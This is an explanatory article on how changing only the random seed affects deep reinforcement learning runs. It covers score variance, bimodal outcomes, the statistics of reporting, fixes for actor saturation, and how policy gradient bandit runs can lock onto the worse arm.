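# Seed sensitivity and divergent strategies across deep reinforcement learning runs

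## What is a random seed, and in what ways can two training runs differ?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that rates the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high numbers. In deep reinforcement learning, the part that learns is a neural network. Engineers have used it to play Go and Atari games and to control robots. Training depends on random numbers at many points, from setting the network's first weights to choosing which moves the program tries, and the computer generates these numbers from a starting number called the random seed. If an engineer retrains with only the seed changed, the second program may score lower than the first. It may also reach the same score with a different strategy, or behave just like the first until both are put in a new environment.

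### An agent in a maze

In a simple example, the environment is a maze on an 11-by-11 grid, and the agent is the program that learns to move through it. The agent starts in the bottom-left cell and moves one cell at a time, and a green door is in the top-right cell. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the door and 0 for every other step. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the agent reaches the door or after 100 steps. A training run is the whole learning process, usually many thousands of episodes, that turns one set of starting weights into one finished agent. Running the finished agent in the maze again only tests it and does not count as another training run.

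The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Here a neural network computes it: the network takes in what the agent observes and gives a probability for each possible move, and the program draws the move from those probabilities. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the basic concepts, writes the policy as π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s, and gives the probability of a whole episode as a product:

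P(episode | π) = ρ₀(s₀) × ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × π(aₜ | sₜ)

The term ρ₀(s₀) is the probability of starting in state s₀, P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is the probability that the environment moves to state sₜ₊₁ after action aₜ in state sₜ, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the agent's policy chooses that action. Any of the three can introduce randomness. The policy therefore helps determine which episodes occur.

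The agent's task is to maximise its return, the total reward of an episode. Designers often add a discount, which multiplies a reward delayed by t steps by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, the reward for reaching a door is multiplied by about 0.82 if the door is 20 steps away and about 0.67 if it is 40 steps away, so the agent gets a higher return by reaching a door sooner.

This maze has a sparse reward, meaning that the agent earns something only when a rare event occurs. Suppose an untrained agent finds the door by chance once in a thousand episodes. The chance that it has still not found the door after a thousand episodes is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. So of a hundred runs with identical settings, about 37 would have had no reward to learn from by then, while a few would have found the door within their first fifty episodes.

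### What a seed controls

A computer's random numbers usually come from a generator, a formula that turns one number into a long sequence with no visible pattern. The same seed gives the same sequence every time. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, went through a well-known learning program to find each place where chance gets in. Applied to the maze, the draws that a seed can fix are these:

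- **Starting weights.** The program fills the network with random numbers before training begins, so two seeds give two different untrained policies. One may lean slightly towards "up" at the first junction.
- **The environment.** If the program builds a new maze for each episode, or varies the starting cell, the seed fixes the layouts and the cells. It also fixes accidents that the designer has added on purpose. In one version of the Atari test games, for instance, the game repeats the agent's previous move with probability 0.25 instead of carrying out the new one.
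- **Sampled actions.** The policy gives probabilities, and a random draw turns them into a move.
- **Order of the data.** Networks learn from small batches of experience, and the program picks or shuffles those batches at random.

Nagarajan and colleagues gave each source of randomness its own generator and seed, so that they could vary one source and hold the rest fixed. In an ordinary experiment, "the seed" controls only the generators that the programmer remembered to seed with it. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, programmers should seed PyTorch, Python and the numerical package NumPy separately. Some other packages also have their own generators.

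No seed is lucky in general. If a programmer adds one line that draws an extra random number early in training, every later number from that generator goes to a different decision, and seed 7 then produces a different run.

No seed controls all the randomness in a training run, and the main remaining source is arithmetic. Computers round their numbers, so the order of addition affects the last digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small units working at once, and in some operations it adds their results in the order they finish, which depends on scheduling. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) describes a second source, an optional feature that times several algorithms for the same operation and uses the fastest. Because the timings are noisy, it can choose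 different algorithms in different runs on the same machine.

Programmers can switch off much of this, though doing so usually slows the program. Even then, PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across versions of the library, across platforms, or between CPUs and GPUs. Nagarajan and colleagues add that two GPU models may produce different results, and that some library functions give repeatable results only when run on a single thread. *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) also lists sensor delays in physical robots as a source of variation.

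Two runs said to "differ only in the seed" share the same code, settings and machine, but they nearly always differ slightly in unseeded noise from the hardware as well. Running the same seed twice may therefore not produce the same agent. To be certain that they had removed every source of nondeterminism, Nagarajan and colleagues checked that their networks' weights were identical across runs at intervals throughout training.

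### How a small difference grows

Even a discrepancy in the sixteenth digit, or one odd move in the third episode, can make two reinforcement learning runs diverge, because each agent produces its own training data by acting. Two supervised learning runs have more in common, since the network learns from the same fixed collection of labelled examples in both, even if it sees them in a different order.

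The dependence is strongest in on-policy learning, where the program learns only from actions that the current policy chose. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (2022) describes a cycle in which the current policy acts until it has gathered enough samples, the program uses them for one update and discards them, and the updated policy gathers the next batch.

Now suppose two routes lead to the green door, both 20 steps long. One goes up the left wall and along the top, the other along the bottom and up the right wall. An untrained policy takes each about equally often. In run A the first success comes by the left wall. The update makes the moves of that episode more probable, so the agent now sets off upwards in, say, 60 per cent of its episodes. More of the successes in the next batch then come by the left wall, and the next update strengthens the preference. In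 run B the first success comes along the bottom, and the same process makes the agent favour that route instead. Neither preference is a mistake, because the routes are equally long. After some thousands of episodes, agent A hardly ever enters the bottom-right of the maze, so its data contain almost nothing from which it could learn the other route.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this divergence in two agents' experience a "cascading effect", and regard it as the reason deep reinforcement learning is so sensitive to small chance differences. The program they studied was off-policy, meaning that it could learn from actions chosen by earlier versions of the policy, which it stored in a replay buffer. A buffer should slow the divergence, because old experience of the neglected route stays available for a while. But the agent's own past policies filled the buffer, so the policy still shaped the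 data it learned from, though after a longer delay.

Early random differences do not always lead two runs to different strategies. Whether they do depends on the task and the learning rule. In a maze with a single route, every successful run must end up taking it. If there are several routes but one is much shorter, and the agent keeps trying alternatives for long enough, the better return can lead both runs to the shorter route even if their early episodes differed.

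### Score, strategy and goal

Two training runs can produce agents that differ in score, strategy or behavioural goal. Evidence about one of these is often weak evidence about the others.

The score is the average return of the finished agent over many test episodes. It is the easiest thing to measure, and papers normally report it. When a paper also reports variation in the score, it matters which kind. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, distinguishes the spread between independent runs, the fluctuation of a single run during training, and the noise within one evaluation. Only the spread between independent runs shows how a new seed might change the score. A hundred test episodes with one agent give a precise estimate of that agent's score, but they don't show how much the score would vary between seeds.

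A strategy is a recognisable way of getting reward, such as following the left wall. Two runs can get the same score with different strategies, as with the two 20-step routes, which have the same return. OpenAI notes more generally that several actions may tie for best in a given state, in which case all of them are optimal. Something other than the reward then has to determine which one the agent takes.

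Strategies can also earn about the same score despite being very different and carrying different risks. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, with a discount factor of 0.99. A 20-step short cut has a trapdoor that ends the episode 18% of the time, while a safe detour takes 40 steps. The short cut is worth 0.82 × 0.99^20, or about 0.67, and the detour is worth 0.99^40, also about 0.67. Conversely, two agents may take the same route but score differently because one bumps into the walls more often.

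An agent's behavioural goal is what it reliably steers towards when tested, regardless of what it was rewarded for. The term doesn't describe what happens inside the network. To identify a behavioural goal, a tester usually has to go out of distribution, putting the agent in situations unlike those it met in training. For example, if a green door is always in the top-right corner during training, one agent may learn to head for the door and another to head for the corner. As long as the door stays there, both can take the same route cell by cell and earn the same reward. When the tester moves the door to the bottom-right, the first agent goes to the door, while the second goes to the now-empty top-right corner and stays there.

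Agents that use the same strategy in training may therefore pursue different goals elsewhere. The second agent is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. Competence is part of the definition because an agent that only blundered about after the door moved would have lost its skill, which isn't evidence of a new goal. A single test is seldom enough to identify an agent's goal. An agent that follows the door to the bottom-right might be heading for green things or for doors, and telling which requires another test with a red door and a green wall.

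Two agents can use different strategies and still have the same goal. For example, the agent that goes along the left wall and the agent that takes the bottom route may both head for the door even when it is moved.

### Bimodal outcomes, underspecification and path dependence

A bimodal outcome is a set of results that falls into two separate groups, such as success and failure. If five runs in the maze learn a 20-step route and score 0.82, and five never find the door and score 0, the average is 0.41, a score that no run received. Runs can also be bimodal in strategy without differing in score, as when ten agents perform equally well but five take each route.

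In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a supervised training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different predictors that do about equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. The same idea applies to the maze, with agents in place of predictors and return in place of accuracy, because "go to the green door" and "go to the top-right corner" fit the training task equally well.

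D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a different fault, in which the training task favours the wrong solution. Suppose fog hid the door in one training episode out of twenty. Heading for the corner would then earn more than looking for green, and we would expect every run to learn the corner, whatever the seed. With underspecification, runs can learn different solutions. Agreement between seeds therefore doesn't show that the agents learned what the designer intended, since a badly designed task can produce agreement too.

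Path dependence means that the final agent depends on the particular course of its training, including chance events and the order of tasks. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, contrasts it with cases where the final result is overdetermined and small changes along the way make no lasting difference. Path dependence differs from underspecification, which concerns the solutions a task permits rather than how training reaches one of them. A task can have many equally good solutions even if the learning rule leads every run to the same one. A task can also have a single best solution, with some runs ending at a worse one because of early bad luck.

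Variation between seeds is one of several properties that the post groups under path dependence. Another is whether inspecting an agent halfway through training predicts how it will turn out. For example, if a training procedure produces the wrong goal half the time, the question is whether one can tell early which runs will go wrong. A run whose outcome was determined by its starting weights would look the same in a table of final results as one whose outcome was changed by a chance success in episode 4,000. The post hypothesizes, without proof, that these properties tend to occur together, and expects the answers to vary with the task and the network.

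## How much do scores vary when only the seed changes?

In an early study, *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues trained the same program ten times on each of two simulated robots, changing only the seed. They used TRPO (trust region policy optimization), an on-policy method that limits how far a single update can change the policy. They split each set of ten runs at random into two groups of five and plotted each group's average score over the course of training. The two curves differed significantly for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner rewarded for moving forward (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016), but not for Hopper, a one-legged robot (p = 0.18).

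In such a test, t is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the gap expected from the spread within the groups. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both groups come from the same source, as they did here.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports the HalfCheetah result with the same t and p values. The two papers share three authors, so this is almost certainly one experiment published twice and shouldn't count as a replication. Henderson and colleagues used the result to criticise papers that averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best few.

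The experiment shows that such a split can happen but gives little indication of how often. A well-calibrated test would give a p-value this low in only about one random split out of 600, so either the split was rare or the test overstated the significance of the gap. In a milder example from *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two algorithms on HalfCheetah with five seeds each and got p = 0.031, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 259 to 1,564 points for the difference. That would count as a clear win for one algorithm at the usual threshold of 0.05, but the two algorithms had the same true performance. Even a test that works perfectly will find a significant difference at that threshold in one in twenty comparisons between equal algorithms.

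### Why the average can mislead

Suppose that 70 per cent of an algorithm's runs score 100 and 30 per cent score 0. The long-run average is 70, which no run ever scores. Two teams now train this algorithm five times each and publish their averages. The probability that k of a team's five runs succeed is

P(k) = C(5, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of five.

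| Successful runs | Team's average | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 20 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 40 | 13.2% |
| 3 | 60 | 30.9% |
| 4 | 80 | 36.0% |
| 5 | 100 | 16.8% |

The chance that the teams report the same average is about 27 per cent (the sum of the squared probabilities). The chance that their averages differ by exactly 20 points is about 43 per cent (twice the sum of the products of adjacent probabilities), which leaves a 30 per cent chance that they differ by 40 points or more. If one team had presented its copy of the algorithm as a new method, it would have had about a 15 per cent chance of reporting an improvement of at least 40 points. With twenty runs per team, the chance of a gap that large in either direction drops to about 1 per cent.

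Small samples can also hide the problem. In 37 per cent of cases (0.7³ + 0.3³), three runs of this algorithm all succeed or all fail, so the team sees no variation.

*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model rewrites the code of reinforcement learning algorithms and keeps the versions that train better. In one task, MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Runs of the winning program either solved the task, scoring about −130, or failed, scoring exactly −200. An early test with three seeds included two failures and averaged −178.6. Over ten seeds, the same program succeeded eight times and averaged −144.9. If the true failure rate is 20 per cent, about one in ten sets of three runs will contain two or more failures.

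The same program search produced a more extreme case on a task where a robot arm has to pick up an object and place it. One program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 on three seeds. Li and colleagues list the average of 964.7 as a 141-fold improvement on a baseline of 6.8, and they also print the individual scores, which show that one run learned the task and the other two learned almost nothing.

### How many runs are enough?

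Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test, a version that allows the two algorithms to have different spreads. With N runs of each,

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/N + s₂²/N)

where x̄ is an algorithm's average score and s the standard deviation across its runs. Because N sits under a square root, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs. If researchers accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 20 per cent chance of missing a real improvement, they need about 16 × (s / gap)² runs per algorithm. *What Broke & Why* works this out for language-model training with a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds: 16 seeds for a gain of five percentage points, about 99 for a gain of two. For the 70/30 algorithm, a team would need roughly 300 runs per version to detect a rise in the success rate from 70 to 80 per cent.

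The t-test also assumes roughly bell-shaped scores, and bimodal scores violate that assumption. The bootstrap is an alternative that assumes no particular shape. A computer draws many new samples from the observed scores, allowing repeats, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the resulting averages. However, the new samples can contain only scores that were already observed. If all five runs of the 70/30 algorithm happen to succeed, every new sample averages 100 and the interval has no width.

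In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured how much seed variation affects published comparisons. They trained each of five well-known algorithms 100 times on every game in Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games with only two to three hours of play per game. They then repeatedly drew small sets of these runs to see what a paper with three, five or ten runs might have reported. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs and summarized an algorithm by its median score across the games.

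The medians varied so much between small sets of runs that the published ranking probably had at least one pair of algorithms in the wrong order. Small samples also biased the median. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from that with 100 by 0.03, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human. By comparison, SPR's lead over one rival was 0.08. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that stable medians would take 50 to 100 runs, rather than the 20 or 30 commonly assumed. Few laboratories have the computing power for that. On the full Atari benchmark of more than 50 games, even five runs per game took over 1,000 days of GPU time.

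More recent figures suggest that the number of seeds needed depends on the task. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning under safety constraints, includes a check with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the confidence interval narrowed from about 90 per cent with two seeds to 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. With ten seeds, it was still around 30 per cent on three tasks but around 5 per cent on two others. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to produce similar scores and the next 17 did not.

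### Reporting the spread

Most researchers will keep using a handful of runs, so much of the statistical advice is about how to report them. The simplest option is to plot every run separately. Readers can then tell ten mediocre runs from seven good ones and three failures, which they can't do from an average with a shaded band.

Individual curves become unreadable across dozens of tasks. For that case Agarwal and colleagues recommend a performance profile, which plots, for each score τ, the fraction of all runs that scored above τ:

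F(τ) = (number of runs with score > τ) / (number of runs)

For the 70/30 algorithm, the profile is flat at 0.7 from 0 to just below 100, so a reader can see both groups and their sizes.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean as a single-number summary. It pools the scores over tasks and runs, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. One extreme score can't move it far, and it needs fewer runs than the median to give a stable estimate. The paper pairs it with a bootstrap interval that resamples the runs separately within each task, but found that this interval is too narrow with three runs.

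The interquartile mean can hide failures because it discards the lowest quarter of scores as well as the highest. In the 70/30 example it is 90. If the failure rate were 20 per cent instead of 30, all the failures would fall in the discarded lowest quarter and the interquartile mean would be 100. A researcher who cares about reliability therefore needs the profile as well.

Another remedy costs no extra runs. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) proposes giving both algorithms the same list of seeds and comparing them seed by seed, as a medical trial might compare matched patients. With a correlation ρ between the scores of runs that share a seed, the variance of the difference is

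s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂

so pairing helps if ρ is positive, and with ρ at zero it is no better than independent runs. In a simulation where the seed fixes a shared sequence of outside events, such as market shocks, ρ may well be positive. It is less clear that sharing the starting weights of a neural network has a similar effect.

### Failures that engineers can repair

The most detailed study of where the spread comes from, *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021), also measured that effect. The researchers used DrQ-v2, a program that learns to control simulated bodies from camera images. Its actor network chooses the actions, and its critic network estimates the return that an action will lead to. They picked the five tasks with the highest relative variance from a standard collection, so their baseline figures show a bad case rather than a typical one. They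 trained the program with 40 seeds on each task, for 1,000 episodes per run.

On some tasks, a few runs accounted for most of the variance. In the walker task, a two-legged body has to learn to walk. Several runs had made no progress after 500 episodes, and most of those made none in the next 500 either, while the other runs finished with scores close to one another. The average score was 769, with a standard deviation of 350. Both figures would be the same if about a quarter of the runs had scored 140 and the rest 965, though some of the real runs learned late.

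Bjorck and colleagues then examined possible causes, including the obvious one of a bad start. For each task, they made ten combinations of starting weights and initial random experience and began two runs from each, with all later randomness independent. If some starts were better than others, the two runs should have tended to do well or badly together, but the correlation between their scores was close to zero. A strong effect therefore looks unlikely. With only ten pairs per task, a correlation will often be 0.3 away from zero by chance alone, so they could have missed a modest effect. The result also implies that pairing seeds would gain little here if the runs shared only their starting conditions.

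They also tested whether only a near-perfect policy could earn any reward on these tasks. When they replaced a growing share of trained walkers' actions with random ones, the score fell gradually. The limited number of test episodes added little noise compared with the differences between runs. Poor image processing didn't seem to be the cause of the variation either, since starting with image-processing layers from a successful run barely changed the average standard deviation (181 before, 174 after).

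The failed walker runs differed from the others in the size of the numbers inside the actor. The actor computes a raw number x for each joint and passes it through the function tanh, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. The result sets how hard the joint pushes and in which direction. To improve the actor, the program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the critic's estimate. That calculation includes the slope of tanh, 1 − tanh²(x), which is 1 at x = 0, about 0.01 at x = 3, and about 0.0002 at x = 5. An actor with very large raw numbers therefore has saturated outputs, which means that it pushes every joint at nearly full force and gets almost no signal about how to change.

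All the walker runs seem to have begun with the actor's tanh saturated. Most escaped, some of them late, but the failed runs stayed saturated to the end. Exploration noise did not end the saturation because DrQ-v2 adds it after the tanh. The agent tried different actions, but the actor learned almost nothing from them.

Changing the program gives stronger evidence than watching a few runs, which can only suggest a cause. The most effective change was to rescale the actor's last layer of internal features to a fixed length, which keeps the raw numbers from growing too large. With ten seeds, this cut the standard deviation on the walker task from 350 to 8. A small penalty on large raw numbers cut it to 15. It stayed above 400 with general-purpose ways of steadying training, which were gradually increasing the learning rate, limiting the size of updates, and using smaller starting weights in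 the final layer. The contrast supports saturation as the specific fault on this task.

Bjorck and colleagues combined the rescaling, which they applied to the critic too, with the penalty and some extra early training of the image-processing layers. With 40 seeds per task, the results were:

| Task | Average score, before → after | Standard deviation, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 122 → 228 | 76 → 59 |
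| Finger turn | 279 → 654 | 221 → 183 |
| Hopper hop | 176 → 231 | 90 → 41 |
| Reacher | 678 → 893 | 167 → 120 |
| Walker | 769 → 964 | 350 → 6 |

The improvement differs greatly between tasks. On the walker task, almost all the variation came from a repairable fault, but on the finger task, where a simulated finger has to turn an object, most of it remained. In a wider set of 21 tasks, four of the five with the most remaining variation had sparse rewards. Two further changes helped there. One continued the extra training of the image-processing layers throughout the run. The other changed how the critic learns. The critic makes two estimates of an action's value and normally uses the lower one. Learning from their average instead made it less pessimistic about rare rewards. With all the changes combined, the average standard deviation over the 21 tasks fell more than threefold, and average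 reward rose.

So at least some of what looks like bad luck with a seed is a fault that a few lines of code can remove. It is uncertain how widely this applies. The study covers one agent, with tanh outputs, learning continuous control from images, and Bjorck and colleagues say that other algorithms may need different fixes. Performance got worse on two of the 21 tasks with the first set of changes. An agent that picks from a short list of moves, as in most mazes and board games, has no tanh output to saturate in this way. A run that never finds a sparse reward has a different problem, which repairing the actor's output does not fix.

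### Measurements from 2026

Scores also vary widely in very simple settings. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained agents to walk to any requested cell of an empty 8-by-8 grid within 16 steps, with a reward only on arrival. The 20 runs differed only in their seeds, and each lasted 500 episodes. Dash then tested every trained agent from every starting cell to every goal with exploration switched off, so the test itself added no randomness. The agents reached the goal in 44 per cent of these tests on average, and individual agents ranged from 26 to 67 per cent.

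An engineer could not have identified the good agents from their training records. Seed 16 succeeded in 39 per cent of its training episodes and seed 11 in 41 per cent, yet in the final test seed 16 scored 67 per cent and seed 11 scored 26 per cent. Dash describes the training figures as similar across seeds, which is a slight overstatement because they range from 27 to 46 per cent. Across the 20 seeds, the correlation between training and test success works out at about 0.5, so training success accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in test success.

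Maps of where each agent goes show some of what the success rate leaves out. With exploration off, an agent always makes the same move from the same cell for a given goal, so every journey ends at the goal or in a trap, such as a loop of cells or a wall the agent keeps walking into. Across all of Dash's experiments, which include larger grids and grids with obstacles, journeys from at least half of the cells ended in a single trap for 54 per cent of the combinations of agent and goal, and success there averaged 7 per cent. For another 17 per cent, journeys from at least three quarters of the cells reached the goal, and success averaged 94 per cent. An agent with a middling score often does very well on some goals and very badly on others. Random moves during training can free an agent from a trap, which may be part of the reason why training success predicts test success so poorly. Training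 lasted only 500 episodes, and longer training might well narrow the range of scores.

Success rates vary less between seeds for the goal-reaching agents in *Beyond Success Rates* (2026), which learn offline from a fixed collection of recorded experience. The average variance between seeds is 0.001 to 0.006, equivalent to standard deviations of about 0.03 to 0.08, compared with 0.13 for Dash's agents. This fits the idea that runs diverge because each agent generates its own data, but the tasks and algorithms also differ, and nobody has isolated the effect of data collection here.

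The spread between seeds also affects how to interpret reported improvements. Li and colleagues began their program search from strong open-source code on nine locomotion tasks, and scores improved on all nine. They compared each gain with the combined spread of the old and new versions, √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations across three seeds each. Six of the nine gains were smaller than one combined spread. On Hopper, the average rose by 20 per cent, from 2,361 to 2,833, but the standard deviations were 625 and 520, so the gain was only 0.58 of the combined spread. On a running task for the walker, the gain was 2.6 per cent, but it is better supported than Hopper's because the runs varied so little that it equalled 2.2 combined spreads. If each change were a coin toss, all nine would be improvements only once in 512 times, so some of the improvement is probably real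 even though most of the individual gains are weak evidence.

In Bjorck and colleagues' results, higher scores mostly came with smaller spreads, but the rewritten programs did not always follow this pattern. In another set of experiments, which started from Li and colleagues' own weaker code, the average score for a robot arm learning to open a drawer rose from 3,177 to 4,621, and the standard deviation fell from 1,191 to 55. On HalfCheetah, the average rose from 5,094 to 9,054, but the standard deviation also rose, from 209 to 1,554.

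## How can the same learning rule lead to opposite outcomes?

Identical programs can split into successes and failures even on a task much simpler than teaching a robot to walk. In a two-armed bandit, a test problem named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, the agent pulls one of two arms once per episode and receives a reward. If the reward is always 1 for the better arm and 0 for the worse arm, the environment has no randomness, and two runs that start from the same policy differ only in the random draws that pick an arm. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) proved in *Beyond variance reduction* that, under a well-known learning rule, one run can still end up always pulling the better arm while another ends up always pulling the worse one. The better arm gives a reward on every pull, so the cause isn't a long wait for a rare reward.

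### The learning rule

The policy has one adjustable number, θ, which sets the probability p of pulling the better arm through the sigmoid function:

p = σ(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

At θ = 0 the two arms are equally likely, at θ = −1 the better arm has a 27 per cent chance of being chosen, and at θ = 5 it has a 99.3 per cent chance. With more than two arms, each arm a has its own number θ(a) and is chosen with probability e^θ(a) divided by the sum of the same expression over all arms. This is the softmax policy, and the sigmoid is its two-armed case.

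The average reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p). A policy gradient method moves θ up this slope. The agent doesn't know what the arms pay, so it has to estimate the slope from the arm it just pulled:

estimate = (r − b) × d log π(a) / dθ

Here r is the reward, π(a) is the probability the policy gave to the pulled arm, and b is the baseline, a number the program subtracts from the reward. The derivative is 1 − p for the better arm and −p for the worse one. The baseline does not change the average of the estimate, because its two contributions, −b × p(1 − p) and +b × (1 − p)p, cancel. Engineers normally add a baseline to make the estimates less noisy.

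The natural policy gradient divides the estimate by p(1 − p), which measures how strongly the policy responds to a change in θ. When p is close to 0 or 1, moving θ hardly changes the policy, and the division makes up for this with larger steps. With a step size α, the updates are:

- after a pull of the better arm, θ changes by α(1 − b) / p
- after a pull of the worse arm, θ changes by αb / (1 − p)

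Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes average to α, whatever the baseline. So on average every pull moves θ towards the better arm.

### How a run gets locked in

With a negative baseline, pulling the worse arm lowers θ and pulling the better arm raises it. In both cases, the update makes the arm just pulled more likely to be pulled again, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour.

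Take a starting θ of −1, a baseline of −1 and a step size of 1. If the agent keeps drawing the worse arm, its policy changes like this:

| Pull | θ before the pull | Chance of the worse arm | Chance that all pulls so far were of the worse arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | −2.37 | 91.4% | 66.8% |
| 3 | −3.46 | 97.0% | 64.8% |
| 4 | −4.49 | 98.9% | 64.1% |
| 5 | −5.50 | 99.6% | 63.8% |

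The last column levels off at 63.7 per cent, so in about 64 per cent of runs the agent never tries the better arm, however long training lasts. The probability of never trying it is the infinite product of 1 − p₁, 1 − p₂ and so on, which stays above zero if the p's have a finite sum. The sum is finite here because every pull of the worse arm lowers θ by at least α|b|, which makes p shrink at least geometrically.

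The paper's Proposition 1 says that the chance of picking the worse arm for ever is positive for any negative fixed baseline and any fixed step size. For a starting value θ₀ of 0 or less, it also gives a lower bound:

P(worse arm for ever) ≥ (1 − e^θ₀) × (1 − e^(θ₀ + αb))^(−1/(αb))

In the example, the bound is 0.632 × 0.865, or about 55 per cent, compared with the true 64 per cent. With a step size of 0.1, the bound drops to about 1 per cent, while the product itself is about 5 per cent. The bound can be very loose. When the agent starts with even odds (θ₀ = 0), the bound is zero, but with a step size of 1 and the same baseline, the agent has a 41 per cent chance of never trying the better arm.

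Lucky runs settle on the better arm just as fast. In the example, 27 per cent of runs draw the better arm first. That pull raises θ by 2/0.269, from −1 to about 6.4, and the chance of drawing the better arm rises from 27 to 99.8 per cent. Nearly every run that ever pulls the better arm stays with it, so about 36 per cent of runs succeed and 64 per cent fail. The first two or three draws determine the outcome of almost every run. Later reversals are possible but rare. If a run at θ = 6.4 drew the worse arm, dividing by a tiny 1 − p would lower θ by about 625, and the agent would in practice never pull the better arm again.

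Chung and colleagues simulated this bandit with a baseline of −1, training 100 runs of 200 pulls at each of three step sizes. The share of runs that settled on the worse arm rose with the step size, from 5 to 14 to 22 per cent. A hundred runs per step size are enough to distinguish 5 per cent from 22, but not 14 from 22. With a smaller step, the agent gets more pulls before its policy becomes nearly fixed, so it has more chances to try the better arm, but successful runs also take longer to settle on it.

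Subtracting a baseline of −1 adds 1 to every reward, so a bandit with rewards of 1 and 0 and this baseline produces exactly the same updates as one with rewards of 2 and 1 and no baseline. Committal behaviour can therefore arise in any task where even poor actions receive a positive reward, if the program uses no baseline or one that is too low.

### Why equal variance can still give different fates

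The standard theory of noisy gradient methods predicts progress from the curvature of the objective and from the average and variance of the gradient estimates. In this bandit the variance is

(1 − p − b)² / (p(1 − p))

which is zero at b = 1 − p. Moving the baseline away from that value by the same amount in either direction gives the same variance. Suppose θ is −2, so that the better arm has a 12 per cent chance, and shift the baseline by 1.5 each way. With a step size of 1, θ then changes as follows:

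| | Low baseline (−0.62) | High baseline (2.38) |
|---|---|---|
| After the worse arm (88% of pulls) | −0.70 | +2.70 |
| After the better arm (12% of pulls) | +13.6 | −11.6 |
| Average change | +1 | +1 |
| Variance | 21.4 | 21.4 |

The last two rows alone are not enough to distinguish these baselines. With the low baseline, most pulls push θ further down, and the average change is positive only because of a rare large jump up, which becomes rarer with each step down. With the high baseline, most pulls bring θ back up. Because the agent learns only from its own pulls, a run that drifts down makes fewer of the pulls that would correct it.

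Chung and colleagues show in Proposition 2 how the outcome depends on the shift ε. When ε is below −1, a run can settle on the worse arm. Between −1 and 1, the policy converges in probability to the better arm, meaning that the chance of it being noticeably worse than the best policy shrinks to zero as training continues. At 1 or above, θ exceeds any given level at some point, but the proof doesn't show that it stays there. A high baseline keeps pushing the agent away from its recent choices, which protects it from committing too early but can also stop it from settling on the better arm.

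With three arms, even the minimum-variance baseline can fail. Chung and colleagues used arms with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The minimum-variance baseline can lie below 0.7, in which case each pull of the middle arm makes the agent more likely to pull it again, and a run can settle there. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 has a higher variance, but every pull raises the probability of the best arm, and the run settles on that arm with probability 1. In simulations that started with a 0.6 per cent chance of pulling the best arm, some runs with the minimum-variance baseline settled on the middle arm. The same baseline performed very well when all arms started equally likely, so the risk depends on how unfavourable the starting policy is.

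They trace the problem to on-policy learning and prove that drawing arms from a separate policy can remove it. The separate policy keeps every arm's probability above a floor, which may shrink over time, but more slowly than 1/√t. The agent reweights the results to correct for the difference between the two policies. The learned policy then converges in probability to the best arm with any bounded baseline, but the agent keeps pulling arms that already look bad.

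### Speed and certainty

The ordinary policy gradient, which does not divide by p(1 − p), lowers θ by only α|b|p after a pull of the worse arm. The steps shrink as p falls, and after t such pulls p is roughly 1/(α|b|t). The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so the infinite product is zero and the agent is certain to try the better arm eventually.

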